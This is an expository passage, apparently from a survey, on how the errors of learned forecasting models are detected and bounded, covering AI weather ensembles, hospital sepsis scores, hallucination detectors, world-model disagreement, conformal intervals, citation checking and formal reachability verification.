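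Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. Suppose 36°C and 40°C are equally likely tomorrow, and the local record is 39°C. A deterministic model trained to minimise its squared error will predict the average, 38°C, so it will never forecast the record. A physics-based simulation follows one possible course of the weather, so it will predict either 36°C or 40°C and correctly forecast half of such records. It looks better on records even if it contains no more information about tomorrow's weather.

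Ensembles avoid this problem because a single ensemble can include forecasts of both 36°C and 40°C. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles from Google on heat in 2022, including FGN, which they call WeatherNext 2. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also better calibrated. For every 100 records that its three-day forecasts implied, about 97 occurred, compared with 148 for the physics-based ensemble.

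A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2's. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its overall score for forecasting them was still lower than WeatherNext 2's.

The result also depends on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. That estimate contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, neither the learned ensembles nor the physics-based ensemble was consistently better. At 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles were again better, but by a smaller margin. They missed 50–52% of station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

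This reply largely answers Zhang and colleagues on heat, at least for the forecasting systems of 2022, but it doesn't answer Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Madrid, so the models' training data probably included similar heat from somewhere, whereas FourCastNet's training data included no strong tropical cyclones from anywhere. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may still have trouble with events beyond their training data.

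### Small disturbances that fail to grow

In the real atmosphere, a very small disturbance grows faster than a larger one. This is the strict meaning of the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the starting state of several models. The resulting differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, but in the learned models they grew at a slow, steady rate, however small the initial change.

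The researchers also trained networks to predict the past from the present. These networks remained useful to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. Physical equations fail quickly when run backwards because friction and similar processes destroy information about the past. A model that can reverse these processes has not learned them as they work in nature.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes such as individual gusts. The learned model picks up the average effect of these processes on large weather systems, but not the rapid error growth that comes with them. In terms of the rollout bound, its L is lower than the atmosphere's, which would help explain why it forecasts so well.

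Pangu-Weather, a model with separate versions that step 24 hours or one hour at a time, suggests a trade-off between reproducing the butterfly effect and forecasting accurately. The one-hour version comes closer to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Some of that gap may instead arise because the one-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often.

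The missing effect matters when forecasters judge uncertainty by slightly changing the starting state, because a model that damps small errors will make the forecast look more certain than it is. Newer ensembles instead learn how widely their forecasts should spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them, including the AIFS ensemble, and found that the spread grew realistically for large weather systems. At scales of about 400 km, three of the ensembles already had as much spread at the first step as the physics-based one, so there was little growth left to test. The fourth, NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of that spread and did not catch up. All the forecasts started on the same day in June 2021, so other weather might give different results.

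### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Hospitals have used learned forecasts for longer, mostly as risk scores. One of the most widely used was the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It produced a single score rather than a rollout, so it was simpler than the patient models tested on past records.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At a typical alarm setting, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the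 model when the study appeared.

Even the model's modest AUC depended on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) counted only the scores from before such signs appeared, and the model then did about as well as chance.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to the news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Each hospital may therefore run a somewhat different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

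Some newer tools have been studied for their effect on patients' survival as well as their accuracy. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues studied a model called COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, 2024). After the model was introduced, the death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected. The study compared periods before and after the introduction, so other improvements in care may account for part of the difference.

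### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Doctors act on forecasts, so a forecast can change a patient's outcome, whereas a weather forecast does not change a storm's path. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model used this way can do harm while its accuracy appears to hold up or even improve.

Suppose a hospital treats 200 cancer patients with radiotherapy, half of whom have fast-growing tumours. A model correctly predicts that 40% of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% of the others will survive a year. To spare patients a hard treatment that it expects to do little good, the hospital stops treating anyone whose predicted chance is below 50%. But without radiotherapy, only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive the year.

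| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Survivors among 100 with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among all 200 | 110 | 90 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die, but the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A calibration test would show that 20% of the first group survived instead of the predicted 40%. The hospital might conclude that these patients were even sicker than the model predicted. If it retrains the model on the new records, the prediction becomes 20%, the calibration is perfect again, and withholding treatment looks even more justified.

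The original forecast was correct for patients who received the usual care, so this is not confounding. The mistake was to assume that patients with a low chance of survival would benefit little from treatment.

If a model is perfectly calibrated for every group of patients both before and after a hospital starts using it, then survival in those groups has not changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model has been of no use for decisions.

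Successful prevention has the opposite effect. Suppose a sepsis model correctly estimates a 30% risk for each of 100 patients. Doctors respond with early antibiotics, and only 10 of the 100 develop sepsis. The forecast was accurate and helped prevent 20 cases, but judged by the recorded outcomes, it overstated the risk threefold. If 10% of the other patients on the ward also develop sepsis, the model's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

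A model retrained on these records would predict low risk for such patients. The alerts would stop, the doctors would no longer treat early, and the 20 cases would return. The hospital cannot tell a false alarm from a successful warning using the records alone, so it needs to compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors did not see the alert.

Weather services have this problem only when they forecast the consequences of weather. An evacuation can make a prediction of 500 deaths look wrong, but ECMWF scores predictions of wind speed, which an evacuation does not change.

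### Why hospitals are harder than weather

Part of the difference is how soon forecasts can be checked. ECMWF can check a full 15-day AIFS forecast after 15 days. A hospital finds out within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but a model like Delphi-2M, which predicts disease decades ahead, may be obsolete before anyone can score its longest predictions.

Weather services can also compare a learned model with ECMWF's physics-based model to see whether the learned one is better. When the two disagree about a storm, forecasters can weigh both forecasts. Doctors have no comparable equations for predicting the course of sepsis. They can compare a model's predictions with their own judgement, but that judgement has already shaped the records the model learned from.

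Both fields need stable data, and even in weather the data sometimes change. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model, changing how it represents sea ice and the ocean. The upgrade also changed the starting states for the AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, so that they described the weather better. But Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% in tests with the new starting states.

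ECMWF found the problem before the switch because it had five months of trial data from the upgraded system. It added this data to the training set for a new version, AIFS v2, which it launched on the same day as the upgrade. The new version also predicts ocean waves, with errors in wave height about 10% smaller than the physics-based model's. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version's errors in Arctic temperature near the ground were still up to 30% larger than those of the old version with the old starting states. When the researchers checked the forecasts against direct observations, the losses were less evident, and the AIFS ensemble still generally beat the physics-based model in the Arctic.

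Hospitals rarely get five months' notice of changes that affect their models. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% as the pandemic began, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified, but staff had to deal with them before anyone could check.

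LeCun's example of controlling blood sugar is closer to weather forecasting than most medical forecasts are, because a sensor reports the result within hours and physiologists have equations for the effect of insulin. A controller still changes the outcome it predicts, but it can record each dose and soon measure the effect. A five-year cancer forecast has neither quick feedback nor such equations, and the treatment doctors choose because of it may determine whether it comes true.

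## Tests of signals that warn of a wrong prediction

A planner that must act before it can check a prediction needs a warning that the prediction may be wrong, and so does a reader who can't look up the answer. Most tests score these warnings by AUROC, which is another name for the AUC used for patient forecasts. Here it is the chance that a wrong prediction gets a higher warning score than a right one.

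### Asking the same question several times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the repeated-question test for confabulations into a measurement. The language model answers a question ten times, with random sampling. A program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

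H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose the model gives the schoolteacher's birthday as 14 March six times, 2 September three times and 9 June once. Then

H = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. A developer can set a threshold and withhold any answer above it.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. An entropy based on exact wording reached only 0.691, because a model can phrase one correct answer in many ways. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, but the grouping is sometimes wrong. In one case, it counted 1998 and 1 October 1998 as different answers for the launch date of a television service.

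Semantic entropy did less well in later tests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66. *BEACON* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, measured 0.595 on its own benchmark. Li and colleagues drew five answers per question instead of ten and used different models, which may explain part of the drop. But a signal that needs only one answer, the improbability of the model's own wording, scored 0.67 to 0.76 on the same questions.

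The warning also weakens within a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that followed it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, which made up about four fifths of the total. A false premise in the text narrows what the model is likely to write next, so repeated samples agree more.

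### Comparing several dynamics models

A deterministic dynamics model gives the same prediction every time it is run on the same input, so repeated runs can't warn of an error. Engineers instead train an ensemble of models from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. Some uncertainty penalties use this disagreement.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether disagreement between copies of a prediction network tracks physical error. They used DINO-WM, a world model that LeCun co-authored. It predicts internal states deterministically, as he recommends. In the simulated task, a small disc pushes a T-shaped block. Khan and Šiljak trained three copies of the prediction network. They also trained a separate readout that converts each predicted state into a block position, so that they could measure errors as distances.

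Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error one step ahead under familiar conditions. By step 15 of a rollout, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. A planner compares whole rollouts, so it would use the signal where it is weakest.

The researchers then changed the simulated world partway through a run. On a slippery floor, the one-step error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any change in friction did.

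To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames in the model's input with copies of the current frame, which removed all evidence of how the block had been moving. The predictions hardly got worse, even on the slippery floor. The networks were therefore making little use of the block's motion, which would have revealed a change in friction. Every training recording had the same friction, so learning to detect it would not have improved the networks' predictions during training. Adding more networks would not help if they all failed to use the same evidence.

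The ensemble had only three members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the published DINO-WM, and the study covered one task. But the published model also made little use of the block's motion, so the short training doesn't explain that result.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a different failure in Dreamer-type models. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift back towards familiar states that the real system had not reached. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift. Disagreement kept rising in their rollouts, but it became a poor guide to which predictions were worst.

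Disagreement between copies of a model gives a better warning in some tests. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five copies of a model of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when a trained policy chose the actions, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. For two other types of model, tested over a range of starting states and actions, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42. Disagreement can therefore be useful, but developers have to check how well it tracks error for each model and for the kinds of action their planner will choose.

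Even a signal that tracked prediction error perfectly would not measure danger. In a simulated navigation task from *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), 36–40% of episodes planned with an ensemble ended in a collision. Another model had larger prediction errors, but the two training runs listed for it had collision rates of 16% and 18%.

### Separating randomness from ignorance

A wide spread of predictions can mean that the system is random or that the model has not learned it well. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

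Take the pen that falls to the left six times in ten, and two models that each give a probability for "left". If both say 60%, they agree completely, and the remaining uncertainty is randomness. If one says 100% and the other 20%, the average is again 60%, but now the models disagree about how the pen behaves. Entropy separates the two cases:

disagreement = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the forecasts.

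In the first case this is 0.67 − 0.67 = 0. In the second it is 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42 nats.

Repeated rollouts from a single model can't make this separation, because a model that has correctly learned about the pen will still produce different futures. Semantic entropy has the same problem, since a language model asked ten times to name a European capital may give ten different correct answers.

A planner can also go wrong by treating harmless variation as error. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for a drone that looks for the place shown in a photograph. If a building hides part of the route, several views behind it are plausible, so the model's single predicted view may differ from the photograph even on the right route. A separate module learns which differences this uncertainty can explain, and the planner penalizes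 a route only for the rest. The module consistently improved the choice of routes.

The kind of uncertainty a model faces depends partly on its inputs. Khan and Šiljak point out that a quantity such as friction acts like randomness if the model can't infer it from its inputs, even if an engineer could measure it exactly.

### Errors on which every sample agrees

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a language model's error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. On the other errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and the questions. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the wrong answers tended to look more certain than the right ones.

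Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples but about as many that stayed the same, so resampling misses a larger share of their errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one small Llama model's hallucinations on a reading dataset were identical in all ten samples.

Dynamics models can also agree on a wrong prediction, as the forecasts of Hurricane Lee showed. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's members disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

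Information from outside the model can expose such errors. A second language model may answer correctly, since different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A robot can compare each prediction with its next observation. In the car example, the gap between the two rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor it roughly doubled. But this warning comes one step late, so it helps the car only if there is still room to turn.

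### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is wrong. Developers train it on answers they have marked right or wrong. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a probe called SAPLMA scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering, well above semantic entropy. It scored 0.86 to 0.93 on judging whether a model had called a software tool correctly, but only 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries of news articles. None of the 16 detectors exceeded 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use such detectors to check clinical notes.

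Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe on different examples from the same dataset, which helps a probe because it can learn patterns specific to that dataset. Farquhar and colleagues got the opposite ranking, with a probe at 0.687 and semantic entropy at 0.790. Their probe did worse when they trained it on questions from another dataset.

Probes are also less accurate on self-consistent errors, though their accuracy drops less than that of semantic entropy. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.91 on varying errors and 0.81 on self-consistent ones. Training the probes on a different dataset lowered the average on self-consistent errors to 0.75. That average rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the researchers also fed each answer to a second language model and used that model's activations. Part of this gain may come from the second model's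 greater knowledge, since larger second models helped most.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for world models that needs no labelled errors. The researchers take two successive states from a recording, add random noise to the second, and train a network to remove the noise, given the first. They then apply the network to the world model's predictions, treating each as a noisy version of a real state. The size of the network's correction serves as the warning. Because the internal state is a grid in which each cell describes a patch of the image, the correction also shows where the error is.

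In tests on DINO-WM in two simulated mazes, MEND detected errors with an AUROC of 0.80 in the first and 0.69 in the second, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple statistical baseline. It located errors better in the second maze, with an average precision of 0.87 against 0.71 in the first, where a random ranking of patches would score 0.50. Applying its corrections reduced the error by only 6% and 3%.

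The researchers counted the half of predictions with the larger errors as wrong, so the scores measure how well MEND separates larger errors from smaller ones, rather than invented scenes from real ones. MEND also doesn't take the action into account. If the action is a push to the left but a world model predicts the normal result of a push to the right, the predicted state is one the system could have reached, and MEND may not flag it. Alrasheed and colleagues tested a separate check of whether the prediction fitted the action, but it scored 0.49, no better than chance.

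### Stated probabilities

A language model can state how confident it is in its answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, its stated confidence was a weak warning of error, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.68 on question answering. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, which needs a separate test that groups predictions by their stated probability and counts how many in each group were right.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 100 of its answers, of which 75 are right, and 60% to the other 100, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the average calibration error is 10 points. A second model gives the same answers but assigns 65% confidence to every one. Since 130 of the 200 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong answers. A useful warning signal has to be well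 calibrated and also distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

The same test works on dynamics models that sample many futures, such as the patient model TWICE and the weather ensembles.

### Turning past errors into an interval

Conformal prediction works with any model, including a deterministic one that gives no probabilities. It measures the model's errors on past cases and uses them to draw an interval around the next prediction.

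Suppose an engineer has 99 past rollouts of the ball on the table and wants an interval that contains the true stopping point 90% of the time. She sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. The rule, which *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies to a robot that might spill a bottle, is to take the error in position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90,

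where *n* is the number of past cases and α is the accepted failure rate. If the 90th smallest error is 6 centimetres, the interval is the predicted stopping point plus or minus 6 centimetres.

If the new rollout comes from the same process as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. The 90% figure holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the interval will then be wide.

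The 90% is an average over possible sets of past rollouts and over situations. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another. With 99 rollouts, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky set may give an interval that contains the result only 85% of the time. Coverage can also vary between situations. If one rollout in ten takes place on a tablecloth, the interval could reach 90% by containing every result on bare wood and none on cloth.

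### Covering a whole rollout

A robot has to avoid the table edge at every step, not only the last. Suppose the engineer makes a separate 95% interval for each of 20 steps. If the misses were independent, the chance that a rollout stays inside all 20 intervals would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the misses all fell in the same 5% of rollouts, the chance would be 95%. It would be zero if every rollout missed exactly one interval and the misses were spread evenly across the steps, even though each interval would still hold 95% of the time. The separate intervals therefore give no guarantee that the whole path will stay inside them.

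One fix is to lower the failure rate allowed at each step. If it is 0.5%, the chance of at least one miss over 20 steps is at most 10%, regardless of how misses at different steps are related. But the rule then requires at least 199 past rollouts, and with exactly 199, the largest error among them sets the interval's width.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) instead gives each past rollout a single score. In the simplest version, the score is the largest error at any step. The engineer again takes the 90th smallest of 99 scores, and with 90% probability the new rollout stays within that distance of the prediction at all 20 steps. This works however the errors within a rollout depend on each other, because each rollout counts as one case. A single width is larger than the early steps need, since their errors are small, so researchers usually weight the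 steps differently. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) estimates how many steps a model can predict before its error passes a chosen limit.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language model agents that work in steps. At each step, conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels, and the guarantee covers the task only if every set contains the right label. Nobody knows the right labels while the agent is working, so the developer also needs a rule based on observable information, such as calling a person whenever a set doesn't contain exactly one label.

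For free text, such sets can contain the right answer but be too large to be useful. If a model has no information about the schoolteacher's birthday, a set with a 90% chance of containing it must include about 329 dates.

### When a planner chooses the cases

The guarantee no longer holds if the new cases are selected differently from the old ones, as they are when a planner selects them. In the earlier example, a model scores 999 of 1,000 pushes correctly and overrates one. An interval of zero width would be right for 99.9% of pushes chosen at random, but the planner chooses the overrated push, for which the interval is wrong.

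Engineers can collect the old rollouts with the planner in control. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) requires old and new rollouts to come from the same system and controller. But if the planner uses the interval to choose safer actions, its behaviour changes and the old rollouts no longer match. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) adds a second calibrated boundary, which keeps the planner near states that occurred in the calibration data.

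Cao and Bansal adjust the interval while the robot moves. Their method compares each prediction with the next observation and updates the working failure rate α:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the interval, and a success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one prediction in five misses. This works without exchangeability. After *T* steps, the share of misses is within 17/*T* of the target, so 170 steps bring it within 10 percentage points. But this is an average over time, and the misses may come together at the one moment when the robot is near the edge.

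The method then searches the interval for the most dangerous state and hands control to a backup policy if that state is too risky. Cao and Bansal tested it on a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed recorded attempts with four safety systems. When the camera images were ten steps out of date, their method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. When the tomato jerked out of the pan, a system based on ensemble disagreement also rescued many. In a separate simulation with altered conditions, that ensemble system had the fewest failures, but it often stalled without finishing the task.

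Cao and Bansal cap the interval at a width calibrated on whole past rollouts so that it can't grow without limit. Their guarantee for the capped interval therefore needs exchangeability again, and they acknowledge that the backup policy can violate this assumption by taking actions that those rollouts didn't contain.

| Signal | Use on language models | Use on dynamics models | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
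| Disagreement | Semantic entropy of repeated answers | Spread between separately trained models or random rollouts | Misses errors that all samples share |
| Internal activity | Probes trained on marked answers | MEND's proposed correction to the predicted state | Probes weaken on unfamiliar data, and MEND can pass a plausible result of the wrong action |
| Stated probability | Confidence given with the answer | Share of random futures that contain an event | Can be right on average without singling out the wrong predictions |
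| Conformal prediction | A set of possible answers or labels | An interval around a prediction or a whole rollout | Loses its guarantee when a planner or a changed setting makes new cases unlike old ones |
| Gap between prediction and observation | Needs an outside source | Available at each step from sensors | Arrives after the action |

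## Tests of checks against sources, physical laws, proofs and trials

Most of the warning signals in those tests come from the model itself, so they miss errors that every sample or every copy of the model shares. Comparing the model's output with something outside the model can catch such errors, but what it can be compared with depends on what the model predicts.

### Looking up the source

A reader who doubts the birthday a chatbot gives for a schoolteacher can look for a document that states it. Many chatbots now search the web and cite the pages they use. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested such citations in *Cited but Not Verified* by giving 14 models 130 research questions. Software split each resulting report into claims and opened the cited pages, and a language model judged whether each page supported the claim citing it.

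For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers let models search longer, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. A working link to a relevant page is therefore little assurance that the page supports the claim.

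The test was strict because a claim failed if the page didn't mention it, and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some that the model may not have meant to attribute to that source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that measured citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The paper itself found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. Newer models may do better, but a claim that matches its source can still be false if the source is wrong.

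Looking up sources is of little use for checking a dynamics model, because no document describes a future state. An engineer can look up the friction of a varnished table and find that the model has learned the wrong value, but no reference work lists where a particular ball will stop tomorrow.

### Running code and checking proofs

Some text, such as a program, can be checked without a source. Suppose a language model writes a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The program passes tests on 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2028, but fails on 2100, which is not a leap year.

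*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) grades the evidence that an AI agent has correctly moved a program to a new system. It gives no weight to the agent's own report that the job is done. Comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's provides much stronger evidence, but misses errors on untested inputs.

*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, contrasts code that passes tests with code proven correct for all cases. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. A language model can propose many faulty proofs without doing harm, because the checker rejects them.

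This depends on the checker accepting only real proofs, which is the first of four conditions that *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) sets for relying on a safety proof. It also depends on which statement someone chose to prove. If the specification defines a leap year as any year divisible by four, the faulty program has a valid proof.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) adds that such guarantees hold only in a domain that someone has declared in advance and a program can recognise, such as polynomial equations up to the fourth degree. The schoolteacher's birthday isn't in any such domain, because it doesn't follow from any set of rules.

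### Physical laws and replayed recordings

An engineer can check whether a dynamics model's rollout obeys the laws of physics. Such a check could detect that the ball in Pong left the screen and reappeared, or that the box jumped into the humanoid's hand.

A check against physical laws would not catch the error in the model of the ball on the table, which wrongly predicts a fall. The predicted ball slows steadily, never gains energy and never jumps. Its 8% loss of speed per step would be correct on a smoother table, so the prediction breaks no physical law. Similarly, a calendar check on text rejects a birthday on 31 February but accepts a wrong birthday if the date exists.

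Physiological limits work similarly. Software can reject a negative blood glucose level, but not a predicted rise from 150 to 180 mg/dl after a dose of insulin, because glucose often rises after a meal. A better check compares two rollouts that differ only in the dose. If the larger dose leads to higher glucose, the model has learned the wrong effect, as did the plain network that Prendin and colleagues tested. This check requires knowing the direction of the effect, which doctors know for insulin but may not know for a new drug.

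For models that predict an internal state, errors in the decoder can hide a violation or create a false one.

Replaying recorded actions, as WorldOracle does, tests whether a prediction is right for a particular system as well as physically possible. A single recording can show that the ball on the table stops earlier than the model predicted. But if the outcome is partly random, one recording is weak evidence. If a model gives a pen a 40% chance of falling to the right, one fall to the right doesn't show that the model is wrong, so an engineer has to replay many recordings and compare the predicted frequencies with the observed ones.

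A replay can also exaggerate errors, because the recorded steering responded to the real road. If the predicted car drifts half a metre to the left, the recorded steering won't bring it back, although a driver who saw the drift would correct it. And a replay can't test an action that nobody took. The nearest equivalent for language models is a set of questions with known answers, which doesn't directly measure accuracy on questions outside the set.

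### Bounding every state a model can reach

Formal verification replaces individual test rollouts with a calculation that covers all of them. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the method's central object, the forward reachable set, which contains every state a system can reach from a given range of starting states.

Suppose a sensor shows only that the ball's starting speed is between 0.96 and 1.04 metres per second. The model multiplies speed by 0.92 at each step, so after one step the speed is between about 0.88 and 0.96. Repeating this calculation and adding up the distances shows that the model always predicts the ball will stop between 1.20 and 1.30 metres from its starting point. This result covers all of the infinitely many starting speeds in the range, while test rollouts can check only a finite number of them.

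A neural network is harder to bound. One common type of unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive input unchanged, so its graph bends at zero. If the input may lie between −1 and 3, the verifier encloses the graph between straight lines. The enclosed area includes outputs that the unit can't produce for those inputs. This overestimate grows from layer to layer, and again each time the verifier applies the network to its own output.

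The shape used to store the set causes further widening. Take the example of a frictionless swing, whose state is its position and speed, scaled so that each full cycle traces a circle. The starting state is uncertain by 1 unit in each direction, which makes a square. After an eighth of a cycle, the square has turned by 45 degrees. A verifier that stores only the smallest and largest value of each quantity has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one that is √2 times as wide. After eight such steps, the swing is back where it started and the true uncertainty is again 1 unit, but the calculated uncertainty is (√2)⁸ = 16 units. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. If the system itself amplifies disturbances, the set widens even more.

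In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) reduce the wrapping effect by storing a tilted shape plus a small remainder. They also split the starting set into pieces and bound each piece separately. Their largest example is a simulated swarm of six linked drones, with 72 numbers in its state, over 100 steps. The calculation took 0.2 seconds and gave position ranges that were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by simulating 100,000 starting points.

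That example shows that the method can handle a large system, but researchers can still verify only small networks. The network in Shen and Chou's speed test had three hidden layers of 96 units and ran for ten steps. When they extended rollouts of a drone with a learned controller to five times the original length, the bounds became infinite in 42% of cases, and splitting cut this to 24%. Bounds on a learned dynamics model for the drone stayed fairly stable over the longer rollouts.

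*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that neural controllers can be verified in practice only up to hundreds of neurons, and that directly verifying planners with millions is intractable. It proposes leaving the large planner unverified and verifying a small controller that follows the planner's paths.

Developers can also build models that are easier to verify. Shen and Chou penalize wide bounds during training, and report much tighter bounds with only slightly worse predictions. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) restricts the network's structure instead. On a model of water tanks, the resulting bounds stayed close to the simulated range over many steps, while those from a standard method diverged for a network with eight layers.

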